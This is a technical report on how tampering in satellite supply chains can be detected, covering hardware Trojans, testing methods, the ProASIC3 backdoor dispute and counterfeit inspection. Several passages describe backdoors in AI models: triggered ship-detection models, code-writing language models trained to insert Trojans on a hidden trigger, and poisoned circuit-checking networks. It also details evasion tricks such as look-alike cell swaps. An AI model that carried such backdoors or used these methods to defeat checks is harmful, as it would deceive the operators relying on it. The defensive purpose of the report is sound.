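# Detecting Tampering with AI Models, Firmware and Hardware in Space Systems

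## Who builds a spacecraft and where its parts can be altered

Hardly any company builds a satellite from scratch. The builder buys chips, circuit boards, sensors, radios, software and, increasingly, AI models from suppliers in several countries and fits them together. ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, lists dependence on complex global supply chains among the main security problems of commercial satellites. Its *Space Threat Landscape* (2025) includes a count of about 10,800 active satellites in September 2024. Most new satellites are small. *Silent Subversion* (Vanlyssel, Roman and Anwar, 2026) cites a figure of nearly 2,800 small satellites launched in 2024, or 97% of all spacecraft launched that year.

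Any supplier could deliberately alter a part, and so could anyone who gets hold of it between companies. The harm depends on what the part does.

### What is inside

The flight computer is a spacecraft's central computer and runs its main software. It carries out commands from the ground, runs the control loops that keep the spacecraft powered and pointed, stores data, and assembles telemetry, the measurements and status reports sent to the ground. Peripherals such as star trackers and reaction wheels are attached to it. A star tracker photographs the stars and matches them against a catalogue to work out which way the spacecraft is facing. A reaction wheel is a motor-driven flywheel that turns the spacecraft one way by speeding up in the other. Most peripherals have their own processor and firmware, the low-level software inside a device.

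NASA's *State-of-the-Art of Small Spacecraft Technology* (2026), a survey of what builders can buy, distinguishes centralised designs, in which the flight computer issues all commands, from distributed ones, in which other components can operate without its commands. The failure of one computer is less likely to disable a distributed spacecraft, but there are more processors whose firmware should be checked.

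A chip called a field-programmable gate array (FPGA) often connects the flight computer to its peripherals. NASA describes FPGAs as a common choice for these connections because they are flexible. The buyer configures the chip's circuits after manufacture by loading a file called the bitstream, so a person who can change the bitstream may be able to change data on its way to the flight computer.

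The radio receives commands and transmits telemetry. The instruments, such as a camera or a radar, carry out the satellite's mission. Engineers call them the payload, a word security researchers also use for the harmful part of an attack. A newer component is the AI accelerator, a processor specialised for the arithmetic of neural networks. It lets a satellite run an AI model on its own images and send down only the useful ones. The model is a file of numbers produced by training on example data, and an inspector can learn very little about what the model will do by reading them.

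Large spacecraft have much the same set of parts. What they usually have more of is money, margin and spare units.

A launch vehicle carries similar avionics (the craft's electronics) for a much shorter job. Its flight computer reads an inertial measurement unit, which senses acceleration and rotation, and steers mostly by swivelling the engines. Separate controllers run the engines, other circuits fire the devices that separate the stages and release the satellites, and a flight termination system ends the flight if the rocket leaves its safe corridor. The ascent takes minutes, so nobody on the ground has time to investigate an unusual reading. Some rockets carry several flight computers that vote, and the majority overrules a faulty unit. This works well against random faults but is little help against an alteration that all the copies share.

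### Tampering and the things that resemble it

Tampering is a deliberate, unauthorised change to a part, its code, its data or its records. Four other problems can look like tampering from the ground.

A defect is an honest mistake, such as a bug in a star tracker's firmware. A counterfeit is a part sold for profit as something better than it is, such as a used chip with a new label, but the seller still wants it to work. Radiation causes faults without human involvement. The mildest is the single-event upset, in which a particle flips a bit without permanent damage. Other strikes can destroy a circuit, and the accumulated dose wears components out over years. Remote intrusion means breaking into a working system over a network or a radio link. In the 2022 attack on the satellite company Viasat, which ENISA cites as a notable case, hackers shut down tens of thousands of modems across Europe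 without altering any part before delivery.

These categories overlap slightly. An intruder who breaks into a control centre and uploads altered firmware is also tampering, and a counterfeit chip may also contain something malicious. The distinction still matters because the right response differs. An operator who finds a bug wants a patch from the supplier, but after tampering, that patch and everything else the supplier delivered are suspect.

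Competent tampering will usually stay dormant during tests. A hardware Trojan is a malicious change to a circuit that typically does nothing until a trigger occurs, such as a date, a location or a rare signal. Its effect could be to switch off a radio or shift a sensor reading by half a degree. An AI model can have an equivalent, called a backdoor, which makes the model give an attacker's chosen output when its input contains a trigger, such as a particular pattern in an image.

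### From chip design to orbit

The Aerospace Corporation, an American non-profit that advises the US government on space, maintains SPARTA (Space Attack Research and Tactic Analysis), an unclassified catalogue of ways to attack spacecraft and the ground systems that control them. Its section on supply-chain compromise has separate entries for the outside code and development tools that programmers rely on, for finished software, and for hardware. Each entry describes a possible attack, not necessarily one that anyone has carried out. The catalogue is a useful checklist for examining each stage of a satellite's life.

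The example in this section is a hypothetical satellite about the size of a microwave oven that photographs coastlines and uses an onboard AI model to pick out ships. The stages of building it are the usual ones.

The first step in building a spacecraft comes before anyone has thought of the mission, when a semiconductor company designs the processor later used in the flight computer. The designers rarely draw every circuit themselves, and instead license ready-made blocks from some firms and use design software from others. An engineer at any of these companies could slip a Trojan into the design, and every chip made from that design would contain it.

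A foundry then makes the chips from the design, and other companies package and test them. Foundry staff have the complete layout and could alter it before production, though they would have to find room for the extra circuitry and work out what the rest of the chip does. *Compromise Supply Chain* (The Aerospace Corporation, 2022), the hardware entry in SPARTA, recommends having custom chips made at accredited foundries because functional testing alone is very unlikely to expose a Trojan. It adds that accrediting the foundry gives no assurance about the design, the packaging or the distributor, and that a trustworthy blank FPGA can still receive a malicious bitstream.

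Distributors ship the chips to a contract manufacturer, whose technicians solder them onto boards and load the first firmware. Someone there could swap a chip for a near-identical one, or leave active the debug port that engineers use to read and rewrite a device's memory during development. The most valuable target is probably the programming station, which writes firmware into each board. The Aerospace Corporation warns that one altered station or master file can give a whole batch the same weakness. Simple chips can be targets too, such as the one that holds a processor's start-up settings. Meanwhile, other companies are taking the star tracker, the reaction wheels and the radio through the same steps, where the satellite builder can't observe the work.

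The builder's programmers write some of the software, take some from open-source projects, and get drivers from the peripheral vendors. An outsider could plant malicious code in a library that the programmers use, and an insider could change the finished program just before loading. Whoever collected and labelled the training images for the ship-detecting model could introduce a backdoor into it, as could whoever published the general-purpose model on which the team built, the team itself, and whoever converted the result to fit the accelerator.

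The builder then assembles the satellite and runs integration tests, which check that the assembled components work as the specification requires. Technicians, visiting vendor engineers and outside test houses all connect equipment to the satellite during this stage, and one of them could load an altered file or falsify a test record. Integration is also the main check on malicious components that arrived earlier, but they may well pass. Vanlyssel and colleagues got one through integration in a simulated satellite, as *SpyChain* (2025) had done before them.

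After that the satellite is shipped in a container. Hauliers, customs officers, warehouse workers and launch site staff may be near it for weeks and could open it, swap a unit or plug something in. The risk is real, since CIA officers once took apart and photographed a Soviet lunar spacecraft overnight while it was in transit. ENISA advises operators to control physical access during transit and storage at the launch facility. A second company usually handles the launch, and the satellite then depends on the rocket's avionics, which have their own supply chain that the satellite's owner has little opportunity to inspect.

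After launch, nobody can touch the satellite's hardware, but many people can still change its code. According to ENISA, the journey from the release point to the final orbit can take up to six months, and command then passes from the organisation that developed the satellite to the one that will operate it. ENISA singles out this handover as a time for heightened security. For years afterwards, operators may upload new flight software, peripheral firmware, bitstreams or retrained models. Each upload creates another opportunity to tamper with the spacecraft from the office where the update is prepared, which often belongs to the original vendor.

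An attacker who alters a chip's design can reach thousands of devices but may not know where they will end up. At the launch site, the attacker can target one chosen satellite, but has little time and a high risk of being seen. A trigger eases this trade-off by letting the attacker alter a common part early and have it act only under conditions that match the intended target.

### Why a satellite is harder to check than a server

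Data centres also buy parts through long supply chains, but if a server behaves oddly, someone can remove it from the rack, copy its memory and examine its chips under a microscope. Satellite operators can almost never do this. They have to diagnose the problem from telemetry, some of which the suspect component may have produced.

Inspection before launch is also difficult because small satellites depend heavily on commercial off-the-shelf (COTS) components. Builders of small satellites have traditionally used these parts by default, and NASA rates them as typically faster, more energy-efficient and cheaper than radiation-hardened alternatives. But Vanlyssel and colleagues point out that vendors typically provide only compiled programs and interface drivers, without source code. A buyer can confirm on a test bench that a star tracker reports the right orientation, but cannot see what else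 its firmware would do under other conditions.

Small production lots make tampering harder to detect. Many tests for malicious circuits compare a suspect chip with a golden reference, which is a chip, file or set of measurements that the examiner knows to be untampered. Establishing that reference often means destroying a few samples. Suppose, as an invented example, that a builder buys five copies of a processor and someone has altered one of them. Cutting two open at random gives a 40% chance of finding the altered one, even if the examiner always recognizes the alteration, and leaves only three to fly. If someone has altered all five in the same way, comparing them with one another won't reveal it. A car manufacturer with a hundred thousand chips can destroy a few dozen for testing, but a mission with one satellite and one spare often has too few to do that.

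Satellites have limited power and limited contact with the ground. A small satellite in low orbit may be in view of a given ground station for only about ten minutes at a time, and that time must be shared between science data and diagnostics. Vanlyssel and colleagues argue that limited power and processing capacity rule out continuous anomaly detection, cryptographic checks on every internal message, and detailed logs. This is a fair description of the cheapest satellites, but perhaps too strong for the industry as a whole, because processors keep improving. Without detailed logs, tampering is harder to detect as it happens and harder to investigate afterwards.

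Finally, one supplier's device may fly on many missions. *SatBleed*, a paper by Planta, Rederlechner, Strohmeier and colleagues at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in May 2026, illustrates this, although it involved no tampering. It examined ready-made radio modules from various vendors and found severe vulnerabilities in their firmware, protocols and design. The researchers compared these findings with publicly available telemetry and inferred that at least 28 missions in orbit were open to hostile takeover. This does not mean that anyone took over 28 satellites. The news service CYSAT later described the problem as a flaw in a single widely used module, but the paper's own summary, which is the better guide, refers to more than one.

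These flaws were accidental, but they give a rough idea of how far tampering could spread. If someone deliberately altered a popular radio at the vendor's premises, the altered radios could end up aboard dozens of spacecraft with different owners, none of whom had done anything unusual. Sharing modules also helps defenders, because a popular module attracts researchers and one operator's discovery can warn all the others. The warning may come too late for satellites already in orbit, unless the vendor can repair the fault with an update and the operators trust that update.

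### What is on the public record

Vanlyssel and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that no publicly confirmed incident in orbit had involved an onboard component generating false telemetry. This is consistent with a broader count from the Center for Security Studies at ETH Zurich, which recorded 407 cyber operations against the space sector in 2025 (Poirier, 2026, *Space Sector Faced More Than One Cyberattack Per Day in 2025*). None of them touched a satellite in orbit, according to *407 ciberataques al sector espacial, ninguno contra un satélite* (Maldonado, 2026), which attributes this to the weak point being on the ground.

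Poirier found the operations by searching Telegram channels, cybercriminal forums and other open sources. This is a sensible way to find attackers who boast, leak or sell, but a state agency that had put a Trojan inside a reaction wheel would have no reason to post about it, so the search could miss it. ENISA points to a public database of attacks on satellites from 1977 to 2019, but notes a lack of consolidated data for the years since.

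The lack of reported cases is weak evidence that no tampering has occurred, because tampering would be nearly invisible. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose ten satellites with malicious parts have flown, and for each, independently, there is a 2% chance that the operator recognised the tampering and disclosed it publicly. The chance of hearing about none of them is then 0.98 to the tenth power, or about 82%. If no such satellite had flown, the chance would be 100%, so the lack of reports barely helps to distinguish the two situations. If the chance of recognition and disclosure were 50%, the 82% would fall to about 0.1%, and the lack of reports would be very strong evidence against ten such satellites having flown. The real chance is surely nearer 2% than 50%, because a satellite that stops transmitting after eight months could have suffered a bad solder joint, a radiation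 strike or a Trojan, and the evidence stays in orbit or burns up.

Such tampering may be rare, because attackers have easier options. Breaking into a ground network takes less patience than planting a component years ahead in a satellite that may launch late or never. Still, attackers have gone to comparable trouble on Earth. Vanlyssel and colleagues cite Stuxnet, malware that an insider had to carry into Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz because no outside network reached the control systems. It falsified sensor values so that operators saw normal readings while hundreds of centrifuges were breaking. Satellite operators, unlike those at Natanz, generally cannot inspect the hardware in person once it is in use.

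## Malicious circuits in chips and the tests that find them

Nobody can open up a satellite in orbit, so the search for malicious circuits has to happen before launch. These circuits are hard to find because the change to the chip can be tiny. A digital chip consists of logic cells, small standard circuits that each do something simple, such as reversing a signal. A chip can have more than a million of them. In one processor design discussed below, researchers removed the barrier between ordinary programs and the operating system by swapping two cells.

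### Trigger and effect

Most hardware Trojans have a trigger circuit, which responds to some condition inside the chip, and a second circuit that produces the effect. *MERO* (Chakraborty, Wolff and colleagues, 2009) describes two kinds of trigger. A combinational trigger fires as soon as several internal signals take rare values together, such as one signal at 0 and two others at 1. A sequential trigger has memory, so it can, for example, count occurrences of a rare event and fire only on the eighth.

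Counters work well as triggers for an attacker who targets satellites. For example, a hypothetical 24-bit counter that advances once a second takes 194 days to fill. If it resets whenever the power goes off, it will almost never fill on a test bench, where engineers often switch units on and off, but it could easily fill in orbit.

A Trojan's effect can be as simple as inverting one signal, but it can also be much larger. *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* (Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues, 2013) describes an earlier demonstration in which a single specially written network message gave an outsider complete control of a processor. Other Trojans leak secret keys or make a chip wear out early. Becker and colleagues consider Trojans that cause early wear to be of limited use, since the attacker can't predict when the chip will fail.

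### How a Trojan gets into a chip

Before a chip design goes to the foundry, engineers write it as code in a hardware description language. Software then turns the code into a netlist, which lists the logic cells and their connections, and finally into a layout, which gives the exact shape and position of everything on the silicon.

A Trojan is probably easiest to add in the code, where a dishonest engineer only has to write a few extra lines to get a working circuit. An outside firm could also put one in a circuit block that it licenses, and the buyer may never read what is inside. A design tool could add cells while it translates the code. Engineers have recently begun using language models to write circuit code, and *Semantic Consensus Decoding* (2026) deals with models trained to insert a Trojan whenever a request contains a hidden trigger.

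A foundry normally receives only a chip's layout, and Becker and colleagues doubt that it could fit much extra wiring into a finished layout. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026) considers the easier attack of replacing one logic cell with another of the same size. One person with access to the layout file could do this, including someone who intercepts it on the way to the foundry, and the production line would then run normally.

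How testers can detect a Trojan depends on where it was inserted. If someone alters the layout at the foundry, the finished chip differs from its design, and an inspector who has the design can look for the difference. If the Trojan was already in the design code, the chip matches its design, so comparing the two won't reveal it.

### Logic testing

The most direct test is to feed the chip a long list of input patterns and compare its outputs with those of a simulated or trusted version of the circuit. This test finds a Trojan only if one of the inputs happens to activate its trigger.

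The odds are easy to work out. Suppose the trigger needs q independent signals to take their rare values at the same moment, and each does so with probability p. One random input then fires it with probability p^q, and N random inputs fire it at least once with probability

1 − (1 − p^q)^N

If, for illustration, p = 0.01 and q = 4, a single input has a one in 100 million chance, and ten million inputs raise that chance to only about 9.5%.

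A tester could raise the chance to 95% by applying about 300 million inputs, which would take three seconds on a chip that accepts 100 million inputs a second. But the attacker can add signals more easily than the tester can extend the test. With eight signals instead of four, reaching 95% would take about nine and a half years. Real signals are rarely independent, so the formula is a guide to how fast the problem grows and shouldn't be used to certify a particular chip.

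For a test to reveal a Trojan, the trigger must fire, and the altered signal must also travel through the rest of the circuit and change an output that the tester can see. Nobody can test every possible Trojan one by one. Chakraborty and colleagues calculate that about 100 billion different Trojans are possible in a circuit of just 451 gates, even counting only those with at most four trigger signals.

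Their method, MERO, generates test inputs using a trusted netlist. It first simulates random inputs to find which internal signals have a rare value. It then takes the inputs that produce the largest number of rare values and flips their bits one at a time, keeping a flip if it makes more signals take their rare values at once. The program stops when every such signal has taken its rare value at least a set number of times, usually 1,000. The idea is that if each signal has taken its rare value often enough individually, the combination an attacker picked will probably have occurred too.

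Chakraborty and colleagues tried this in simulation on eight standard test circuits, with up to 100,000 randomly generated Trojans for each. They compared it with random inputs and with the patterns factories use to find manufacturing defects. The averages were as follows.

| Inputs | Two-signal triggers: fired | Two-signal triggers: Trojan exposed | Four-signal triggers: fired | Four-signal triggers: Trojan exposed |
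| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Factory defect patterns | 74.6% | 58.1% | 19.7% | 13.4% |
| 100,000 random inputs | 98.8% | 88.2% | 88.7% | 72.3% |
| MERO | 99.4% | 94.0% | 93.5% | 82.8% |

The poor result for defect patterns is the most useful one for a satellite builder, because purchased chips have normally passed those tests. The tests check for faults in the gates the designer included, which don't include a Trojan's gates.

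MERO's advantage over random inputs is less impressive than the averages suggest. On four-signal Trojans, the whole improvement came from two of the eight circuits, and random inputs did very slightly better on average on the other six. MERO clearly saves test time, since it needed about 85% fewer inputs in the two-signal trials. The trials were also fairly easy. A signal counted as rare if it took its rare value up to 20% of the time, and a serious attacker would choose much rarer signals. Four independent signals at the 20% limit would all take their rare values together about 160 times in 100,000 random inputs.

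There is a practical obstacle as well. MERO needs the netlist, and the buyer of a commercial off-the-shelf chip doesn't have it.

### Power, heat and radio emissions

A hardware Trojan takes up space on the chip and draws a little current even if it is never triggered. Side-channel tests look for such physical traces of a circuit's activity, including power use, timing and electromagnetic emission. They are especially useful because the tester doesn't need to guess the trigger.

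*Trojan Detection using IC Fingerprinting* (Agrawal, Baktir and colleagues, 2007) sets out the basic procedure. The tester takes a few chips from a family, runs them all on the same inputs and records their power use over time. The average of these traces, together with the normal variation between genuine chips, is the fingerprint. The tester then inspects those chips destructively to confirm that they were clean. Finally, the tester runs the same inputs on every remaining chip and uses a statistical test to check whether its trace is further from the average than normal variation would explain.

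This kind of test is weak because manufacturing differences between chips can easily be larger than a Trojan's contribution. Suppose, with invented numbers, that genuine chips draw 100 milliwatts on average with a standard deviation of 2, and that a Trojan adds 0.1. A threshold that wrongly rejects 5% of good chips would catch about 5.5% of altered ones, which is hardly better than rejecting chips at random. Repeating the measurement doesn't help much, because it averages out instrument noise but not the manufacturing differences, which are fixed in each chip.

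Agrawal and colleagues partly solved this problem with Karhunen–Loève expansion, a technique that separates the patterns in which genuine chips vary a lot from those in which they hardly vary. For example, a slightly leaky chip tends to draw more power throughout the trace. If the tester removes that shift, the remaining spread might be 0.02 milliwatts instead of 2, and an extra 0.1 milliwatts at one point in the trace would stand out.

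The method detected Trojans a thousand to ten thousand times smaller than the main circuit, which was a good result for 2007. But the power use was simulated, and the lower limit still leaves an attacker about 10,000 transistors to work with in a chip of 100 million. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledged that finding smaller Trojans in chips of that size would require companies to design the chips differently. Chakraborty and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches, using MERO's inputs to increase activity in the trigger circuit so that its current is easier to measure.

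### The golden-reference problem

Fingerprinting needs golden chips, meaning chips known to be free of Trojans. These are hard to get in small lots and don't exist if an attacker has altered every copy. Taking a chip apart and comparing it with the original design also won't reveal a Trojan that was already in that design.

Researchers have tried to avoid the problem by comparing a chip with itself. One method measures the current in different regions of the chip. Manufacturing differences tend to affect neighbouring regions alike, so a region is suspect if it draws more current than its neighbours after allowing for its expected activity. Another method runs the circuit through the same sequence of operations several times. A clean circuit should draw the same current each time, but a Trojan with a counter in it will be in a different state on each pass and may draw a slightly different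 current. This method needs no trusted chip, but it will miss a Trojan whose activity repeats along with the rest of the circuit.

A chip's designer can also build in sensors. Zhang and Tehranipoor, of the University of Connecticut, proposed spreading ring oscillators across the chip. These are loops of gates whose frequency falls slightly when nearby circuits draw current, so they measure power use locally, where a small Trojan makes more difference. Becker and colleagues object that sensors of this general kind usually still need a golden chip to establish the right frequency, and that whoever alters the chip can alter the sensors too. A satellite builder also can't add sensors to a finished commercial chip, such as a processor, an FPGA or an AI accelerator.

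### Looking at the chip itself

If an inspector has the layout file, the most thorough test is to photograph the chip and compare the images with the file. *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (Puschner, Moos and colleagues, 2023) reports what is probably the best public trial of this method, using four chips from successive manufacturing generations with nominal feature sizes from 90 down to 28 nanometres.

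One group, the red team, made ten small changes at random positions in the layout file for each chip. It put four logic cells in places meant for filler and swapped six existing cells for others. Editing the files created mismatches with the real chips without the expense of manufacturing altered ones. The blue team looked for the changes by grinding and etching away the silicon from the back of each chip to expose the lowest layer, photographing that layer with a scanning electron microscope, and using software to compare every cell with the design file.

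| Generation | Logic and filler cells | Added cells found | Replaced cells found | False alarms | Imaging time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 136 | 34 hours |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 6 | 23 hours |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 15 | 53 hours |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 360 | 36 hours |

Finding 37 changes among 3.4 million cells is impressive, and the false alarms are few enough for a person to check by eye. Chakraborty and colleagues wrote in 2009 that validating a single chip this way could take months. Here the microscope needed one to two days, but each imaged area was only about one to two square millimetres. At the rate achieved on the 28-nanometre chip, imaging a large, 100-square-millimetre processor would take about five months on one microscope.

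The three misses were all on the newest chip, and Puschner and colleagues thought better images or software might fix that. In 2026, Dorschel and colleagues reanalysed the same photographs, comparing the patterns of vias, the tiny vertical connections that show up as bright dots. They found that some cells with different functions have identical via patterns when seen from the back, so a sharper microscope looking at the same layer won't tell them apart. The 28-nanometre library had five identical pairs, the 90- and 40-nanometre libraries had one each, and the 65-nanometre library had none, though several of its pairs were very close. Nearly all were logical opposites, such as a cell that passes a signal on and a cell that reverses it.

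Their software found all 24 replaced cells, including the three that Puschner and colleagues had missed, with fewer false alarms at 90 and 28 nanometres. At 65 nanometres it produced more than 5,000 false alarms because it classified bright specks in the images as vias. The red team had chosen its replacements at random, but a knowledgeable attacker would swap cells that look alike. To show what such swaps could achieve, Dorschel and colleagues altered the design of Ibex, an open-source processor core. Three swaps in a 65-nanometre version, or two in a 28-nanometre version, made the processor treat every program as if it had the highest level of privilege.

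They didn't manufacture these processors. The Trojan had no trigger, so a test that tried to read protected memory would have exposed it, but adding a trigger would have taken many more swaps. The weakness is still worth removing, because the remedy has little effect on the chip's performance or size. If the designers avoid the nine cell types in the five identical pairs, an attacker has no look-alike to replace. For the 28-nanometre design, this increased area by 0.013%, reduced speed by 0.047% and increased power use by 0.022%.

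### Are older chips easier to inspect?

This matters for spacecraft because radiation-hardened parts often come from older production lines. The RAD750, a processor that has flown on many NASA missions, belongs to the 250- and 150-nanometre generations, which are older than any in the trial.

The results suggest that replaced cells are easier to find on older generations of chips. The blue team found all 18 on the three older chips but only three of the six on the newest, a 28-nanometre chip. If the generation made no difference, all three misses would fall on the newest chip only about 1% of the time. Dorschel and colleagues also found that cells look more alike on average at 28 nanometres, even after removing most of the image noise, and they expect the trend to continue in smaller generations.

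However, the study examined only one chip and one cell library from each generation, so the difference could partly be due to the library. The 90-nanometre chip had an identical pair, while the 65-nanometre chip had none. Radiation-hardened chips also tend to use specially designed cells, with duplicated storage or extra isolation, and neither team looked at any. These cells might be easier to tell apart because they are larger, or harder because designers build them to a common pattern. An old chip is probably a better candidate for imaging than a new one, but a buyer would need to check its particular cell library.

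The advantage may not last, since space companies are moving to newer processes too. NanoXplore's NG-Ultra, a radiation-hardened FPGA, uses a 28-nanometre process. Imaging also destroys the chip, whatever its generation. Dorschel and colleagues note that the non-destructive alternatives either need a particle accelerator as an X-ray source or can't resolve enough detail.

### Changes below the wiring

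Becker and colleagues designed a Trojan that leaves every wire and transistor in place, so that even a careful photograph would not reveal it. Transistors depend on dopants, small amounts of other elements that the manufacturer adds to the silicon. One type of dopant creates regions where negative charges carry the current, and another creates regions where positive charges do. By swapping the two types in parts of an inverter, a cell that normally reverses its input, Becker and colleagues could make it always output 1.

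One demonstration altered a random number generator based on the one in Intel's Ivy Bridge processors. The generator encrypts a changing number with a changing key, both of which an outsider normally can't predict. The altered version fixes the key and most bits of the number at values known to the attacker, who chooses how many bits to leave free. With 32 free bits, for example, the 128-bit output has about four billion possible values instead of 2^128, few enough for an ordinary computer to search. The output still looks random to everyone else, and it passed both the generator's built-in self-test and a standard set of statistical tests. On a satellite, such a generator might produce the keys that protect the command link.

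The Trojan has no trigger, adds no gates and leaves the visible layers unchanged, so Becker and colleagues described it as practically invisible to optical inspection. A year later, Sugawara, Suzuki and colleagues (2014) showed in *Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits* that this claim was too strong. They stripped a purpose-made chip down to the layer where the wiring meets the transistors and examined it with an electron microscope. Differently doped regions charge differently under the beam, so they appear lighter or darker. This contrast distinguished all four combinations of dopant and surrounding silicon.

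Imaging the dopants took up to 16 times as many images as imaging a layer of wiring. Twelve years later, Dorschel and colleagues still expected uniformly good dopant images of a whole chip to be expensive and difficult. So Becker and colleagues were wrong that a microscope can't show dopant changes, but mostly right that an inspector checking millions of transistors is unlikely to see them. A reasonable compromise would be to image dopants only in the most sensitive places, such as the random number generator and the circuits that check privileges. The inspector would again need the layout to find these places.

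### Searching the design with machine learning

Comparing a chip with its design cannot reveal a Trojan that was already in the design's code, so someone has to check the code itself. Reading hundreds of thousands of lines by hand is slow, so researchers have turned to machine learning.

*TrojanLoC* (2025) uses a language model trained on circuit code to convert each module, and each line within it, into a list of numbers that represents what the code does. Separate classifiers use those numbers to predict whether a module contains a Trojan, which type it is and which lines are responsible. The method works from the code because a single line can expand into thousands of gates, and much of its meaning is then hard to recover. Its training and test collection has more than 17,000 designs with Trojans from four families. *Demystifying Gate-Level Localization of RTL Trojans* (2026) addresses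 the harder case, in which the inspector has only the netlist and no golden chip. This is closer to the situation of a company that has licensed a block without its source code.

Such tools could be useful even if most of their alarms are false. Suppose, for illustration, a design has 2,000 modules, one of them malicious, and a detector catches 95% of malicious modules and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones. It would flag about 21 modules, which an engineer could read carefully in a few days.

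The 95% in that example is suspect because a detector trained on four families of Trojan may learn only what those families look like. A good score on new examples from the same families is weak evidence that it would find a fifth. A better test would leave an entire family out of the training data and see whether the detector still finds it. Even this test would be easier than facing a real attacker, who can run a published detector privately and revise the Trojan until it passes. Dorschel and colleagues cite work from 2022 that attacked existing Trojan detectors using reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error. A clean result from a machine-learning detector is currently little evidence that a capable attacker has not tampered with the design.

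Attackers may also target the detector. *Semantic Consensus Decoding* mentions research on planting backdoors in neural networks that check circuits. Its own defence protects models that write circuit code, and it remained effective when between 1% and 10% of the training examples were malicious. However, the defence assumes that attackers hide their triggers in parts of a request that don't describe the circuit's function, and the paper leaves triggers within the functional requirements to future work.

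### The ProASIC3 dispute

Researchers made nearly all the Trojans in this research themselves. The best-known claim about a commercial chip came from Sergei Skorobogatov of the University of Cambridge and Christopher Woods of Quo Vadis Labs, who studied an FPGA called the ProASIC3. The American company Actel, later part of Microsemi, designed the chip in 2002 and launched it in 2005. Actel also sold a radiation-tolerant version for spacecraft.

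Skorobogatov and Woods (2012), in *Breakthrough silicon scanning discovers backdoor in military chip*, searched the debug port of a ProASIC3 chip for undocumented commands and looked for hints in the programming files that the maker's software produced. They found functions protected by a secret key. Ordinary power analysis would have needed hundreds of years to recover the key, but a more sensitive side-channel technique took a day. With the key, they said, someone could read the chip's configuration, reprogram it or disable it, even if the customer had locked it. They reported that every chip in the ProASIC3 family and three related families had the same key.

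An early draft became public by accident in May 2012, and news reports soon claimed that China had planted a backdoor in American military chips. Skorobogatov denies having said so. Schneier (2012), in *Backdoor Found (Maybe) in Chinese-Made Military Silicon Chips*, quoted another researcher who thought the backdoor was probably a debugging feature, perhaps part of a circuit block that Actel had bought from someone else. That researcher thought it highly improbable that a manufacturer could have added anything so complex, though it could have re-enabled a disabled feature.

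Microsemi replied that the function was an internal test facility, that it had disabled the facility in all shipped devices, and that nobody could enter it on a programmed chip without the customer's passcode. It also pointed to a higher security setting that blocks passcodes altogether. Skorobogatov and Woods answered that customers had to set a special fuse to get this protection and that the company didn't tell them about it. They said their technique could also extract the passcode, and that the highest setting was vulnerable to a different attack. According to Skorobogatov, Microsemi later reviewed the findings with them and confirmed that they had found the factory test interface.

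On this evidence the ProASIC3 did not contain a hardware Trojan, because the function appears to have been the manufacturer's own. The two sides agreed that it existed but disagreed about how well it was protected. The case is somewhat encouraging for satellite builders because two outsiders found an undocumented function without the design files or a golden chip. Finding it was easier because it responded to commands on a standard port, which a Trojan that activates only on a rare combination of internal signals wouldn't do.

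An attacker would also need a connection to the debug port, and many circuit boards leave it unconnected after development. The risk is greater on a satellite whose flight computer is connected to the port so that operators can reconfigure the FPGA in orbit. Skorobogatov and his colleagues developed ways to make the attack slower and more expensive on existing chips, but he wrote that only a new chip design could remove the weakness.

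## Counterfeit parts, false test records and custody up to launch

Photographing a chip layer by layer takes days and destroys it, so builders can't do it for most of the parts in a satellite. Instead they buy from suppliers they trust, check what arrives, keep the paperwork and guard the hardware until launch. Engineers developed these measures mainly to catch fraud, bad workmanship and damage. Some also work against tampering, but others are almost useless against it.

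### Accepting a part for flight

The first check is the buyer's review of the supplier before placing an order. The Aerospace Corporation recommends buying from the original manufacturer or one of its authorised distributors, and requiring documented approval for any exception. Exceptions are hard to avoid because spacecraft designs can outlast the production of the chips in them. Independent brokers may then hold the remaining stock, and some of it may be used parts removed from scrapped boards, cleaned and relabelled.

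When a delivery arrives, inspectors compare the parts' markings with the paperwork and examine the packages under a microscope. They may then X-ray the parts and test them electrically. Finally, they open a few from each lot to look at the silicon inside, a step called destructive physical analysis.

Two standards from SAE International, an engineering standards body, cover this work. *AS5553E Counterfeit Electrical, Electronic, and Electromechanical (EEE) Parts* (2025) is for companies that buy parts and build them into equipment. They are expected to pass its requirements down to their suppliers and to do more checking on more important parts. AS6171 sets out test methods for use when authorised sources are unavailable or inadequate. It began as a master document with 11 accompanying sheets, according to Heinichen's *SAE AS6171 Test Methods Standard*.

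The table gives a rough idea of what each kind of check can find.

| Check | Relabelled or used part | Working part that someone has altered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Review of source and paperwork | Often, if the part's history has a gap | Only if the alteration happened during that gap |
| Microscope and surface tests | Usually: sanded surfaces, new ink over old, worn leads | Rarely |
| X-ray | Often: wrong chip size or internal wiring | A substituted or extra chip, but not a small circuit change |
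| Electrical test across temperatures | Often, if the part is a lower grade than its label | Only if the test fires the trigger |
| Opening samples | Usually: the maker's marks on the silicon are wrong | A substituted chip; a small change only with full imaging |
| Reading back stored settings or code | Sometimes | Yes, if the part gives an honest copy and the buyer has a golden reference |

Most of these checks look for traces of the past that the seller of a relabelled part is trying to hide. An altered part can be new, correctly marked and from the right factory, so it may have no such traces. It may also pass burn-in, in which the laboratory runs parts hot for days to weed out early failures. A week of burn-in would bring the 194-day counter described earlier less than 4% of the way to its trigger.

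Laboratories that follow AS6171 can calculate how well a test plan covers the known types of counterfeit and give the customer a list of the defects it would miss. But SAE International's *AS6171/1 Suspect/Counterfeit Test Evaluation Method* (2016) excludes tampered devices from this calculation, so a buyer could receive an excellent coverage score that does not account for Trojans. The field has started to take an interest in tampering. CALCE (2026), a University of Maryland centre for electronics reliability, lists hardware Trojans and tampered software among the topics of 2024 and 2025.

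### Opening a few parts from a small lot

Opening samples is the most revealing of these checks, but it works badly on small lots. Suppose that someone has altered one part in a lot of 20 and the builder opens five at random. The chance of finding the altered part is 25%, even if the examiner always recognises it, and the five opened parts can't fly. More generally, if a lot of N parts contains k altered ones and the builder opens n, the chance of opening at least one altered part is

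1 − C(N − k, n) / C(N, n)

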